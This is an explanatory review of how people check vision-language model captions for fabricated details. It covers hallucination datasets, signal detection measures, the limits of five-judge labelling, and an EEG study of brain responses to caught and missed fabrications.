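# How people check the output of vision-language models, and when they accept fabricated content

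## What it means to check a vision-language model's output

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and produces text. Many papers call it a multimodal large language model. People use VLMs to caption photographs, answer questions about pictures, describe surroundings to someone who cannot see them, and draft reports on medical scans. The text is usually fluent, but some of it does not match the image. Researchers call this mismatched content a hallucination or a fabrication. Verification is whatever a person does to decide whether an output matches the image. It can be a glance or a slow word-by-word comparison, but a person who cannot see the image has to rely on something else.

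### What a VLM does, and what counts as a hallucination

Developers train a VLM on large collections of images and videos paired with text, mostly from the web (Chiatti, Bernardini and colleagues, 2025, *Mapping User Trust in Vision Language Models*). Encoders within the model turn pictures and words into lists of numbers. One common form of training moves the numbers for a picture closer to the numbers for words that fit it. When the model answers a question, it produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the words already written as well as on the image. The model can therefore mention a kettle that isn't in a picture of a kitchen because descriptions of kitchens tend to include one. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) lists this reliance on language patterns among the likely causes of hallucination, along with noisy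 training data and a poor match between the image and text sides of the model.

*Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a hallucination as content that the image contradicts or does not support. It presents SHEEP, a dataset of 20,000 answers and captions in four languages, in which annotators marked the hallucinated parts of the text. Because the definition concerns only correctness, a caption that omits half the scene contains no hallucination if the rest is right. A factual claim that nobody could verify from the image counts as a hallucination even if it is true. Hedged wording such as "it looks like" does not count, because the annotation rules treat admitting uncertainty as good behaviour. Chen and colleagues also count conflicts with established knowledge, such as mistaking the Louvre for the Egyptian pyramids.

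The errors come in several kinds:

- **False object.** The text mentions something absent from the image. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gives the case of a normal medical image in which the model reports inflammation.
- **False attribute.** The object is there but a property is wrong, as with a blue dress that the model calls red, an example from the same paper.
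- **False relation.** The objects are right and their arrangement is wrong. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the text puts an object to the right of another when it is on the left.
- **False count.** One car becomes two.
- **Misread text.** *HalluScope* (2026) includes numbers and symbols here as well as words, so a speed limit of 80 that the model gives as 60 would qualify.

Papers sort errors into different types. *HalluScope* uses twelve, while *HalLoc* (2025) uses four, including one for errors about the overall scene. Mickus and colleagues use five labels: invention, mischaracterization, misread text, miscounting and other. The red dress and the misplaced object would both be mischaracterizations in that scheme. Inventions and mischaracterizations make up 80 to 88% of the marked errors in SHEEP, according to *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026), a paper on an automatic detector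 trained on that dataset.

Even trained annotators disagree about what is fabricated. Three people judged each SHEEP item, and *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* reports that 80 to 86% of the characters marked as hallucinated were marked by only one annotator. This somewhat overstates the disagreement because it counts characters rather than claims. In one French item about a black sheep, for example, all three annotators marked an invention, but one marked the entire answer while the other two marked separate stretches of it. Annotators also disagreed about how to classify fabrications. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes an answer in which the model says a protest banner carries mathematical symbols. Two annotators labeled the phrase "other", and one marked parts of it as misread text.

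Some disagreements are about whether a true statement can count as fabricated. Annotators marked correct guesses about where a photograph was taken as fabricated, because no sign in the picture gave the place name. Anyone running an experiment on human checking has to decide in advance which sentences are fabricated. Mickus and colleagues found that agreement was highest on answers that human writers had deliberately spoiled and lowest on a random sample of model output. Planted errors therefore make the answer key less disputable, though they may be more clear-cut than the errors a user would meet.

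### Whether the person can see the image

Studies of how well people detect hallucinations cover three quite different situations, and the evidence often mixes them.

A person who can see the image can check each claim against it as often as time allows. In *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations*, Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave forty volunteers this kind of check. Each item showed an image with a short description, and the volunteer had 15 seconds to pick out the one wrong word, or to leave the item blank if everything was right. The researchers then sorted the fabrications into obvious and elusive ones by how many people caught them and how quickly. A person who fails at this task may have looked in the wrong place or run out of time, but the evidence was on the screen.

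When a person saw the image earlier and now reads the text without it, they compare the text with their memory of the image. They can't go back to count the cars, and if they never noticed the colour of a dress, careful reading won't help them recall it. A missed fabrication may therefore reflect how they first looked at the image more than how carefully they checked the text. *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026) recorded the electrical brain activity of 27 people as they read model-generated text, and concludes that detecting hallucinations involves memory retrieval and semantic matching (comparing meanings).

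A person who cannot see the image has only the text to check. Blind and low-vision users are in this position, and so is someone who works with a robot whose camera view they do not share. They can ask whether the answer is consistent, fits common sense and agrees with what they know from elsewhere, but a wrong answer can still pass these checks. In an example from *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025), a VLM said the time of day in a photograph was noon when the right answer was afternoon. Its explanation cited a clock on a building and the position of the shadows. He and colleagues scored the explanation with three existing measures that ignore the image, which are roughly the checks open to a person without the picture. On a scale from 0 to 1, it got 0.98 for supporting the answer, 1.00 for adding information and 0.88 for fitting common sense.

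A low detection rate in the first of these experiments would suggest that participants paid too little attention or had too little time. The same rate among people who cannot see the image might just mean that the text contained no clues that anything was fabricated.

### Four outcomes and two measures

Whatever the situation, a person who judges a sentence either rejects it as fabricated or accepts it as true, which gives four possible outcomes. Take an invented test with 120 sentences, half of them fabricated:

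| | The person rejects it | The person accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated sentence (60) | Caught fabrication: 45 | Missed fabrication: 15 |
| Accurate sentence (60) | False alarm: 6 | Accurate and accepted: 54 |

The detection rate H is the share of fabricated sentences that the person rejects, here 45/60 or 0.75. The false-alarm rate F is the share of accurate sentences that the person rejects, here 6/60 or 0.10.

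Signal detection theory uses these two rates to measure how well a person tells fabricated sentences from accurate ones, and how much the person leans toward accepting or rejecting sentences in general. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains the reasoning. Each sentence gives the person some impression of how wrong it is. Fabricated sentences seem more wrong on average, but the two groups overlap. The person sets a threshold, called the criterion, and rejects any sentence that seems more wrong than that. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. The measure c is the position of the criterion relative to the neutral point, where neither answer has an advantage.

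In the form used by *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases*, a neuroscience paper on perception, the formulas are:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A proportion of one half gives 0, larger proportions give positive values, and smaller ones give negative values. For the invented test, z(0.75) is about 0.674 and z(0.10) is about −1.282, so d' is 0.674 + 1.282, or about 1.96, and c is about 0.30. A d' of 0 would mean that the person cannot tell the two kinds of sentence apart. A positive c means that the person leans toward accepting sentences, and a negative c means that they lean toward rejecting them.

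Now add two more people who take the same test:

| | Fabrications caught | Accurate sentences rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 45 of 60 (75%) | 6 of 60 (10%) | 1.96 | 0.30 |
| Person B | 54 of 60 (90%) | 15 of 60 (25%) | 1.96 | −0.30 |
| Person C | 45 of 60 (75%) | 45 of 60 (75%) | 0 | −0.67 |

The column of caught fabrications doesn't by itself show how well a checker can tell fabricated from accurate text, or how readily the checker rejects text. A and C have the same detection rate, but C rejects three quarters of everything and can't tell fabricated from accurate text. B catches more fabrications than A only because B is more willing to reject text, and their sensitivity is the same.

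The distinction between sensitivity and criterion matters when choosing a remedy. Stanislaw and Todorov cite research on factory inspectors, who often detect fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. This is usually because their criterion changes, and remedies based on that diagnosis would not work if the inspectors had lost sensitivity instead. A warning label on a VLM's output could also change readers' criterion, raising the detection rate by making them more suspicious of every sentence, including true ones.

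Both measures have limits. If a person raises no false alarms, z(F) is infinite, and researchers need a correction before they can compute either measure. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) describes a related problem in tasks where people watch for rare targets. Lower sensitivity should raise false alarms and a more cautious criterion should reduce them, but false alarms that start near zero can barely fall, so the two are hard to tell apart. The criterion can also shift with prevalence, the share of items that are fabricated, which is one half in the invented test. Finally, d' is independent of a person's leaning only if the impressions follow normal curves of equal width, and checking that requires graded ratings rather than a choice between two answers.

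Some experiments do not fit the scheme. Pang and colleagues' volunteers had to find the wrong word, so a person who suspected everything would still have to locate the error. This limits how much general suspicion can raise the identification rate for each fabricated item, but that rate is still a detection rate and does not show how often the same people objected to accurate descriptions.

### Trust and reliance

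Many studies ask people how much they trust an AI system, which is easier than building a test with an answer key. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions and distinguish trust, an attitude that people report, from reliance, behaviour that researchers can observe, such as accepting or rejecting advice. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. For a person checking a VLM's output, these are missed fabrications and false alarms.

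Thirteen of the 22 experiments measured over-reliance and eight measured under-reliance. At least five therefore counted how often people accepted wrong advice but not how often they rejected right advice, which leaves the false-alarm rate unknown. Acceptance is also ambiguous, because the person may have checked the advice or may already have held the same view. Twenty of the experiments therefore asked for the person's own decision before showing the advice, which lets researchers see whether someone abandoned a right answer for a wrong one. That design is awkward for image descriptions, because people seldom write their own caption before reading the model's.

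Reported trust is a poor substitute for evidence of how people check output. Raees and Papangelis note that a person may express high trust in a system that agrees with them, whether or not either is right. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) describes students who trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, because social barriers kept them from asking the experts. That study used interviews and think-aloud sessions about answers to students' questions, and did not involve VLMs.

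There is little evidence on VLMs specifically. Chiatti and colleagues searched a year of publications, found 157 candidate papers on trust in these models and kept 43. Only a limited number of those studied trust through interaction with users. Far more used what the survey calls a "Model-in-the-Loop" approach, in which another AI model approximates the user, presumably because user studies are expensive and need ethical review. *Trust in Vision-Language Models* (Chiatti, Piccolo and colleagues, 2025) repeats the finding, but it has the same five authors and draws on the first paper, so the two count as one survey.

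The second paper also reports a workshop with eight participants in four pairs. One member of each pair wore a blindfold and answered questions about a video based on a description their partner read aloud. The blindfolded players got 75% right on average, the same as GPT-4o given the same text. Their partners then compared a VLM's answers with the correct ones. They had the correct answers from the start, so the workshop could not test whether they would have caught a wrong answer unaided.

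## Which fabricated details people miss

The forty volunteers in the April 2026 study by Pang and colleagues had to catch errors unaided, with the image in front of them. Everyone caught some fabrications, but hardly anyone caught others. In November, several of the same researchers published a larger dataset, built in much the same way. They explain differently in the two papers why most people missed certain fabrications. Both explanations are tentative, partly because only five people judged each item.

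### How the April study sorted fabrications

The images came from AMBER, a test set for hallucination in VLMs. Ordinary captions are short and cautious, so Pang and colleagues wrote a prompt to draw out errors. They told the model to describe everything in the picture, including tiny background objects, exact shades and counts, brand names, materials (such as whether leather is genuine or synthetic), and who is looking at or touching what. Where the picture was unclear, the model had to make a bold guess from context and could not answer "unclear" or "I don't know."

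The volunteers saw short statements about particular details. They had 15 seconds to mark the one wrong word or click "Next" to accept the statement. The researchers called a fabrication obvious if at least four of its five judges found the wrong word, and elusive if at most two did. If exactly three found it, the item was elusive if their median time was above 12 seconds and "neutral" otherwise. The final dataset leaves out the neutral items and has 351 obvious fabrications, 219 elusive ones and 689 accurate statements, so 38% of its fabrications are elusive.

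For a picture of a boat under a cloudy sky, every participant caught the word "cloudless" in a statement about the sky, but only 20% caught "wooden" in a statement about the boat. The median response time for "wooden" was 2.3 seconds, which Pang and colleagues take as a sign that many people accepted the claim without checking it carefully. They may be right, but accepting a statement also took only one click, while rejecting it meant locating a word. A bored participant who clicked through the questionnaire would therefore have missed every fabrication. Including accurate statements discourages people from marking errors everywhere, but not from accepting every statement without checking.

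At five responses per pair, the paper's 4,470 responses cover 894 pairs, but the dataset has 1,259 samples. The 570 fabricated statements would need 2,850 responses, leaving enough for at most 324 of the 689 accurate ones. The researchers do not explain the difference. Many of the accurate statements may never have gone to the volunteers, or several samples may have come from one pair. The gap matters more for the accurate statements than for the fabrications, because the false-alarm rate would have to be calculated from responses to the accurate ones.

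### How much five judges can tell

Suppose that 60% of all people would catch a certain fabrication. The number who catch it in a group of five will vary by luck, and the chance that exactly k of them do is

C(5, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(5−k)

where C(5, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of five. Four or five catches come up about 34% of the time, and two or fewer about 32% of the time. The same fabrication is therefore about as likely to end up obvious as elusive. The labels are much more dependable for fabrications that nearly everyone or hardly anyone would catch:

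| Share of all people who would catch it | At least 4 of 5 catch it | Exactly 3 catch it | At most 2 catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| 80% | 74% | 20% | 6% |
| 60% | 34% | 35% | 32% |
| 40% | 9% | 23% | 68% |
| 20% | 1% | 5% | 94% |

A percentage for a single item is very rough. If one of five people catches an error, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1% to 72%. If all five catch it, the interval runs from 48% to 100%. These intervals overlap, so although it seems likely that "wooden" is harder to catch than "cloudless", the boat example alone does not establish this.

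The November dataset has more items but no more judges per item. For *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) recruited 65 volunteers, raised the time limit to 20 seconds and kept the same labelling rule. Their dataset, ITHV, adds images from a second collection and contains 1,114 obvious, 715 elusive and 899 accurate examples. Elusive examples make up 39% of the labelled fabrications, almost the same share as in April. The researchers counted a response as wrong if the participant hadn't selected the right answer when time ran out, so some of the misses came from people who were still looking. The boat appears again, with "wooden" still at 20% but "cloudless" down from 100% to 80%, a difference of one judge out of five.

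Pang and colleagues tested one part of the ITHV labelling rule, the 12-second cut-off. When they moved it to 8, 10, 14 and 16 seconds, at most 4.86% of 2,036 fabrications changed category. The 2,036 include 207 that fit neither label because exactly three people caught them within the cut-off. The small change is reassuring about the choice of 12 seconds, but the number of judges creates more uncertainty, and moving the cut-off doesn't test that.

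Chance can't explain the whole split, though. If people caught every ITHV fabrication at the same rate of 71%, about 55% of the fabrications would be labelled obvious, which matches the actual share, but only 15% would be caught by two people or fewer. The real figure is probably about twice that. Elusive items make up 35% of the 2,036, and slow responses probably account for few of these, since moving the cut-off from 12 to 16 seconds relabels only about 50 items. Some fabrications seem harder to catch than others, even if the label on any one item near the middle isn't very reliable.

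### Whether the type of claim explains the misses

In the April paper, Pang and colleagues describe obvious fabrications as invented objects or clear mismatches in the scene, and elusive ones as false claims about fine attributes, materials and local relations. The boat example fits this well, since the sky fills much of an outdoor picture and the material of a hull is a finer detail. However, they don't report how many claims of each type fell into each group.

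For ITHV, the researchers reduced each statement to the smallest word or phrase that a person would need to check, then sorted these targets into six types of meaning. The distributions of types for obvious and elusive fabrications were "highly similar". The vocabulary also overlapped heavily, and both groups included objects, attributes, actions, spatial relations, numbers and written text.

The examples in the two papers don't follow the April description very closely either:

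| Fabricated claim | What the image shows | Type of claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sky is cloudless | A cloudy sky | Scene | 100% caught it in April, 80% in ITHV |
| The boat is wooden | A boat whose material is hard to tell | Material | 20% caught it |
| There is a toy gun | A boy and a goose, no toy gun | Object | 100% caught it |
| There is a blue candy | A pacifier, in the same picture | Object | 40% caught it |
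| The curtains match the pillows | Beige curtains, white pillows | Colour | Obvious |
| Someone throws to the left | A throw to the right | Direction | Obvious |
| A person wears a black beret | A black knit cap | Object | Elusive |

People easily caught the errors in the curtains and the throw, which are errors of attribute and relation. Most people missed the candy and the beret or took a long time to notice them, even though these are wrong names for objects, which should be easy to catch. The researchers picked these examples, which can therefore only illustrate the count.

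The ITHV count is better evidence than the April description because it is a count, but it has two weaknesses. Errors in the labels make the two groups look more alike than they are, which could hide a modest difference between types, though probably not a large one. The types are also broad. "Object" covers both a toy gun that isn't there and a pacifier given the wrong name, which are very different to check. The April description may well be right that subtle errors are harder to catch but wrong to tie subtlety to attributes and relations.

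### Plausibility and salience

In the example of the boy and the goose, the image and the type of claim are held constant. Nothing in the picture could pass for a toy gun, but a pacifier could pass for a candy at a glance, and it is normal for a child to have candy. Pang and colleagues suggest that plausible substitutions like this one, and guesses about materials, are harder to catch than direct contradictions of the image. That is a reasonable reading of a few examples, but it combines several properties that could each cause a miss: how likely the claim is in such a scene, how closely the real object resembles the named one, how large the object is, and how much it stands out. Neither dataset includes ratings of these properties, so the published data can't separate their effects.

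The median response time for "wooden" was 2.3 seconds, which suggests that the claim raised no suspicion. If it were hard to catch only because the relevant detail was small, people who looked for it should have taken longer. But the elusive category also includes errors that three of the five people caught slowly, and those do seem to have required a search. The category therefore combines fabrications that people accept quickly with ones they find with effort, and the two presumably need different remedies.

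Separate evidence suggests that VLMs tend to make plausible errors. In *HalDec-Bench*, Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2026) had people check about 104,000 sentences, most of them from captions by ten VLMs. They then used Llama 4, a large VLM, to measure how probable the wording of each sentence was, pairing it with a random image so that the correct image could not affect the result. Wrong sentences tended to be more probable than correct ones. Saito and colleagues connect this to models' reliance on language patterns over the image. Common sense would not help people spot errors that arise this way. However, the study measured probability according to a model, and it doesn't show that people miss the most probable errors most often.

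An older dataset suggests that plausibility isn't enough to make people miss an error. Shekhar, Pezzelle and colleagues (2017), in *FOIL it! Find One mismatch between Image and Language caption*, took captions that people had written and replaced one noun with another from the same broad category, such as "bicycle" with "motorcycle". They replaced a noun only if more than one caption writer had mentioned the object, which kept the errors to things that stand out in the picture. They used only replacement objects that were not listed for the image. They then kept the resulting caption that an automatic captioning system rated most probable for the image, so these errors were meant to be plausible.

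People did very well at spotting wrong words in captions. Shekhar and colleagues collected judgments from 738 native English speakers on 984 captions, with three people judging each caption. The majority was right about whether the caption was correct in 92.89% of cases, and located the wrong word in 97.00%. *CAPTION* (2020), a paper on an automatic method for finding and correcting such errors, also reports that all three people located the wrong word in 73.60% of cases.

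Those two figures allow an estimate of how often one person working alone finds the wrong word. If each person finds it with probability p, independently of the others, all three find it with probability p³ and at least two of them with probability 3p² − 2p³. A p of 0.90 gives 73% and 97%, very close to both reported figures. Under the five-judge rule, errors that 90% of people catch would be classed as obvious 92% of the time and elusive 1% of the time. In the April dataset, 38% of the labelled fabrications were elusive. The 90% estimate may be somewhat too high, because participants marked a word only after judging the caption wrong, so the figures for locating it may leave out errors they never noticed.

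This dataset is weak evidence that people catch errors about prominent objects however plausible the errors are. In *Defoiling Foiled Image Captions*, Madhyastha, Wang and Specia (2018) built simple models that beat the human scores at telling correct captions from altered ones, and one of these models did well even without information from the image. They concluded that the dataset probably contains strong linguistic bias, meaning that the wording alone often gives the altered captions away. Some of the altered captions may therefore have read oddly to people too, and so been less plausible than their makers intended.

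Automated detectors also identify these older errors more reliably than the ones VLMs make on their own. Saito and colleagues measured how often a detector scores a correct sentence higher than a wrong one, where chance is 50%. GPT-5-mini scored about 95% on the captions with a replaced noun and about 70% on captions by GPT-4o. People and detectors may struggle with different errors, but the gap is a reason not to apply the 90% estimate to current VLM output.

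Salience seems to matter a good deal, and plausibility probably matters most for details that people wouldn't inspect unprompted. A proper test would vary the two separately, for instance by planting equally plausible errors on a large object and a small one in the same scene.

### Claims that the image cannot settle

In the November paper, Pang and colleagues say that the boat's material is difficult to determine from the image. If so, a person who accepts "wooden" may not have overlooked anything. They may have looked at the hull, found nothing that contradicted the claim, and given it the benefit of the doubt. More time or care would not have helped much.

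Researchers treat unverifiable claims in different ways. Annotators for *HalDec-Bench* could label a sentence "unknown" if the object was too small to recognise or the sentence described something invisible, such as a smell or the wind, and Saito and colleagues excluded those sentences from their evaluation. The SHEEP rules of Mickus and colleagues, by contrast, count unverifiable claims as hallucinations.

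The April volunteers could mark a word or leave the statement alone, but they could not answer "can't tell", so someone who was unsure would probably have left it alone. The elusive group may therefore include claims that nobody could check as well as errors that careful people could see. This is more likely because the prompt included instructions to name materials and brands and to guess wherever the picture was blurry or dark. Neither paper gives the number of elusive items that were impossible to check. Researchers could estimate it by giving the elusive items to people with unlimited time and a "can't tell" option, and counting how often they choose it.

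The prompt doesn't fully explain the fine-grained errors, though. Saito and colleagues gave their captioning models ordinary instructions, such as to describe the image in detail, and some versions told the model to include only what was clearly visible. Errors about attributes such as colour and texture were still the most common for many of the models. Saito and colleagues describe the errors in general as often subtle and not apparent at first glance. People will also encounter fine-grained errors in ordinary use of VLMs, presumably with fewer wild guesses among them.

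### How often people miss errors overall

Some people catch elusive fabrications and some miss obvious ones, so the share of elusive items is not a miss rate. The ITHV counts still put the overall detection rate between about 50% and 82%, because people caught each obvious fabrication 80% to 100% of the time, each elusive one 0% to 60% of the time, and each of the 207 in between exactly 60% of the time.

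A small follow-up experiment in the November paper gives figures within that range. Ten people judged sentences from longer descriptions by three versions of one VLM, with 100 fabricated sentences from each version. They caught between 60% and 77% of the fabrications, depending on how the researchers had trained the model. Each response took 12 to 13 seconds on average, much longer than the hasty acceptance of the wooden boat. The detection rate excludes accurate sentences, of which there were only ten for every hundred fabricated ones, so a participant who rejected everything would have scored 100%. The prompt for these descriptions also asked for bold guesses.

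Fabrications are still difficult to identify without time pressure. The SHEEP annotators had training, worked at their own pace over a month and could change earlier answers. Mickus and colleagues measured whether annotators agreed that an item contained any fabrication, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random answers would give. Agreement was 0.41 for randomly sampled model output and 0.57 for answers in which human writers had planted an error. With two possible answers, these values mean that a pair of annotators disagreed on about 30% of the model outputs and about 22% of the human-written answers.

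Not all of that disagreement comes from missed errors, since annotators can also differ over what counts as a hallucination. But the writers had instructions to plant errors that a person could find from the image without searching the web, and annotators still sometimes reported no hallucination. Part of the reason may be that the writers could place errors in the background or in remarks that had little to do with the question. Mickus and colleagues attribute it to the subjectivity of the task and to limits on how subtle a judgment one can expect from annotators.

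For *HalDec-Bench*, researchers manually reviewed any sentence that one trusted annotator or two ordinary ones called incorrect, because they considered fabrications harder to detect reliably than correct statements. If three people each have an independent 40% chance of catching an error, at least one of them will catch it 78% of the time, but a majority will catch it only 35% of the time. A majority vote is therefore less reliable than a single person for errors that most people miss, though it works well for errors that most people notice.

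Some fabrications probably remain even after this review. Saito and colleagues audited 539 sentences and found 97% of the labels correct, which leaves about 16 wrong. Only about 16% of the sentences in the whole dataset are labeled "incorrect". If the audited sample had the same mix and all 16 wrong labels were missed fabrications, the annotators would have missed roughly one fabrication in six. That is the worst case, since some of the wrong labels may have been false alarms, but it is consistent with an overall accuracy of 97%.

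## Brain responses to caught and missed fabrications

A person who accepts a fabricated word may have read it without suspicion, or may have sensed that something was wrong and let it pass. The answer is the same in both cases, so researchers can't distinguish them by counting answers. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (ICML 2026), Zhu, Zhong and colleagues looked for the difference with electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They found clear responses to fabrications that participants caught and no reliable response to those they missed. The second finding is much less secure than the first, mainly because participants missed so few fabrications.

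### The experiment

The images came from AMBER, the same test set that Pang and colleagues used. The researchers had a small VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, describe them, and chose 60 descriptions that contained hallucinations. From each, they took one sentence with a clear fabrication and one accurate sentence, for a total of 120. They had GPT-4 check that no sentence violated common sense, so participants needed the image to tell which ones were wrong.

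The 27 volunteers were 19 to 30 years old and mostly students. Each of them went through 120 trials with the same steps:

1. An image appears for 6 seconds. The participant knows that a question about it will follow.
2. The image disappears, and a cross marks the centre of the screen for 1 second.
3. A sentence appears one word at a time, with 750 milliseconds for each word.
4. The participant presses a key to answer whether the sentence matches the image.

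Showing one word at a time lets researchers link a stretch of the recording to a particular word, but it also makes the task unlike ordinary reading. A twelve-word sentence takes nine seconds, and the reader can't return to an earlier word or to the picture, so participants had to compare each sentence with their memory of the image. Since there were 60 images and 120 trials, each image presumably appeared twice, which would have made its second trial somewhat easier.

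The researchers then counted a fabricated word as caught if the participant rejected its sentence and as missed if the participant accepted the sentence. They compared both groups with words from accurate sentences that the participant accepted. Because participants judged whole sentences, a fabrication also counted as caught when a participant rejected the sentence for the wrong reason.

### How well the participants did

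Participants answered an average of about 101 of 120 trials correctly (84.29%), with individual scores from 85 to 112. They correctly judged 90.88% of false relations, 89.30% of false objects and 86.18% of false attributes. The differences between types were not statistically significant, which is consistent with Pang and colleagues' finding that obvious and elusive fabrications had a similar mix of types. However, the experiment had only 13 false relations, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

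Zhu and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate, but their figures imply one. Accuracy on every type of fabrication was above the overall average, so participants must have done worse on the accurate sentences. Weighting the three figures by the number of items of each type gives a detection rate of about 88%. If there were 60 sentences of each kind, the average participant's results looked roughly like this:

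| | The person rejects it | The person accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated sentence (60) | Caught fabrication: 53 | Missed fabrication: 7 |
| Accurate sentence (60) | False alarm: 12 | Accurate and accepted: 48 |

These numbers are estimates. The paper's counts for the three error types add up to 66, presumably because some sentences contain more than one type. With a detection rate of 88% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, sensitivity (d') is about 2.0 and the criterion (c) is about −0.17, which indicates a slight bias towards rejecting sentences.

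The most common mistake in this experiment was to reject a true sentence. Participants were, if anything, a little too suspicious, although the paper is mostly about people who believe false sentences. They knew they were looking for mismatches, and half the sentences had one. Someone who asks a VLM about a holiday photograph has much less reason to doubt each word.

The detection rate is also higher than the 50 to 82% in the ITHV dataset, even though the ITHV volunteers could look at the image while they checked. Much of the difference is probably because Zhu and colleagues selected sentences with clear fabrications, and because participants could get credit for a "no" without finding the wrong word.

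### The four components

The brain's electrical response to a single word is small compared with its other electrical activity. Researchers therefore align many recordings to the moment a word appears and average them, which cancels much of the unrelated activity and leaves an event-related potential (ERP). The peaks and troughs of an ERP, called components, are named with a letter for negative or positive voltage and an approximate time in milliseconds.

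Zhu and colleagues examined four components. They interpret the N100 as early visual processing, which increases with attention, and the P200 as early attention to something complex or unexpected. The N400 is larger for words that do not fit their context. The P600 first became known as a response to sentences that readers had to re-analyse grammatically, but it also occurs when the grammar is fine but the meaning is odd. Zhu and colleagues take it as a sign that the reader is re-evaluating the sentence.

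Researchers disagree about what the N400 and P600 components reflect. Delogu, Aurnhammer and colleagues (2025), in *On the biphasic nature of the N400-P600 complex underlying language comprehension*, describe one family of theories in which the brain builds two interpretations of a sentence in parallel, a quick one that ignores sentence structure and another that uses it. In these theories, the N400 reflects difficulty with the quick interpretation, and the P600 appears when the two interpretations conflict. Delogu and colleagues favour a rival account, in which the N400 reflects the effort of retrieving a word's meaning and the P600 reflects the effort of fitting that meaning into the sentence.

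Their own experiment separated how closely a word is related to its context from how plausible it is. The 28 participants read short German passages such as "Markus left the restaurant. Before long, he opened the menu." Here "menu" is implausible but closely related to "restaurant". The N400 varied with how related the word was, and the P600 varied with how plausible it was. If readers respond to fabrications in image descriptions the same way, the word "kettle" in a description of a kitchen without one might produce little or no N400, even in a reader who catches the error, because kettles are closely related to kitchens.

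These passages had no pictures, but other experiments have found N400 responses when words conflict with a scene. In *Graded expectations in visually situated comprehension*, a verb such as "spills" produced a larger negative voltage about 400 milliseconds after the verb began when nothing in the scene could be spilled. *Eliciting ERP Components for Morphosyntactic Agreement Mismatches in Perfectly Grammatical Sentences* reports a similar response between 300 and 700 milliseconds when people heard a verb that did not match a depicted scene. Researchers, not a VLM, wrote the sentences in both studies, but the results make it reasonable to look for an N400 when people check a description of an image.

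### Which responses differed

Zhu and colleagues divided the scalp into seven regions and compared the three groups of words in each region and time window. The table lists the differences that remained significant after correction for testing seven regions. Brackets give partial eta squared, an effect size between 0 and 1. In this design, it is roughly the share of variation associated with word group after stable differences between people are removed.

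| Component and time window | Caught words larger than accurate words | Caught words larger than missed words |
|---|---|---|
| N100, 50–120 ms | Right temporal, parietal (0.15–0.16) | Occipital (0.23) |
| P200, 120–280 ms | Pre-frontal, frontal, central, left temporal, occipital (0.25–0.41) | Central, parietal (0.32–0.34) |
| N400, 280–550 ms | Central, right temporal (0.23–0.39) | None |
| P600, 550–750 ms | All except parietal (0.18–0.55) | Parietal (0.37) |

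Brain responses to missed fabrications and accurate words did not differ significantly anywhere. The researchers conclude that a missed fabrication does not trigger the early attention and late re-evaluation that accompany a caught one. They suggest that fluent, coherent text may prevent both processes.

The difference in brain response between caught fabrications and accurate words is well supported, at least after the first 120 milliseconds. It is largest in the central region in the P600 window (effect size 0.55). The meaning of this late response is less clear, because participants were searching for a wrong word and the response may reflect finding one. Zhu and colleagues compare their results with reading studies in which words that answered a question produced larger responses than ordinary words.

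A late positive response can also occur without any sentence to re-evaluate. In the visual detection task of *Later Positivity Reflects Post-perceptual Processes*, the voltage between 450 and 650 milliseconds averaged 6.17 microvolts when people were aware of the stimulus and 4.03 when they were not. The late response to a caught fabrication may likewise reflect that the person has noticed it. If so, the response is absent for missed fabrications because the person didn't notice them, and its absence doesn't explain why they were missed.

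The N100 results are the least secure. The test statistics in the main text correspond to p-values of about 0.04 for the two differences between caught and accurate words, but the appendix gives 0.008 and 0.009. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were none.) If the main text is right, neither these two differences nor the occipital difference between caught and missed words would remain significant after the correction. The timing is also a little suspicious, since 50 to 120 milliseconds is very early for someone to have read a word and compared it with a remembered picture. Earlier words in the sentence may already have alerted the reader. Fabricated words might also look different on the screen. Zhu and colleagues don't describe checking that their groups of words had similar lengths and frequencies, as Delogu and colleagues did.

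The differences between caught and missed words fit the researchers' account less well than the summary suggests. If missed words resemble accurate ones, caught words should differ from both groups in the same places. This happened in only one of the four cases, the central region in the P200 window. In the occipital region in the N100 window, caught and accurate words were almost indistinguishable (p = 0.87). In the parietal region, caught words differed significantly from missed words, but not from accurate words, in both the P200 and P600 windows. In these cases, responses to missed words were probably also smaller than responses to accurate words, which the account does not predict. Noise in the averages for missed words could easily produce this pattern.

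### Whether people register a conflict without noticing it

Brain responses to caught and missed words did not differ significantly in the N400 window. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people may subconsciously register a conflict even when they go on to accept the sentence. If so, part of the checking works and only the later steps fail.

If missed fabrications produced a conflict that people didn't notice, the N400 should be larger for missed words than for accurate ones. It was not significantly larger in any region, and in the central region, where caught words stood out most, the p-value was 0.56. A non-significant difference between caught and missed words is not enough to show a hidden conflict, because a response halfway between those to caught and accurate words could fail to differ significantly from either.

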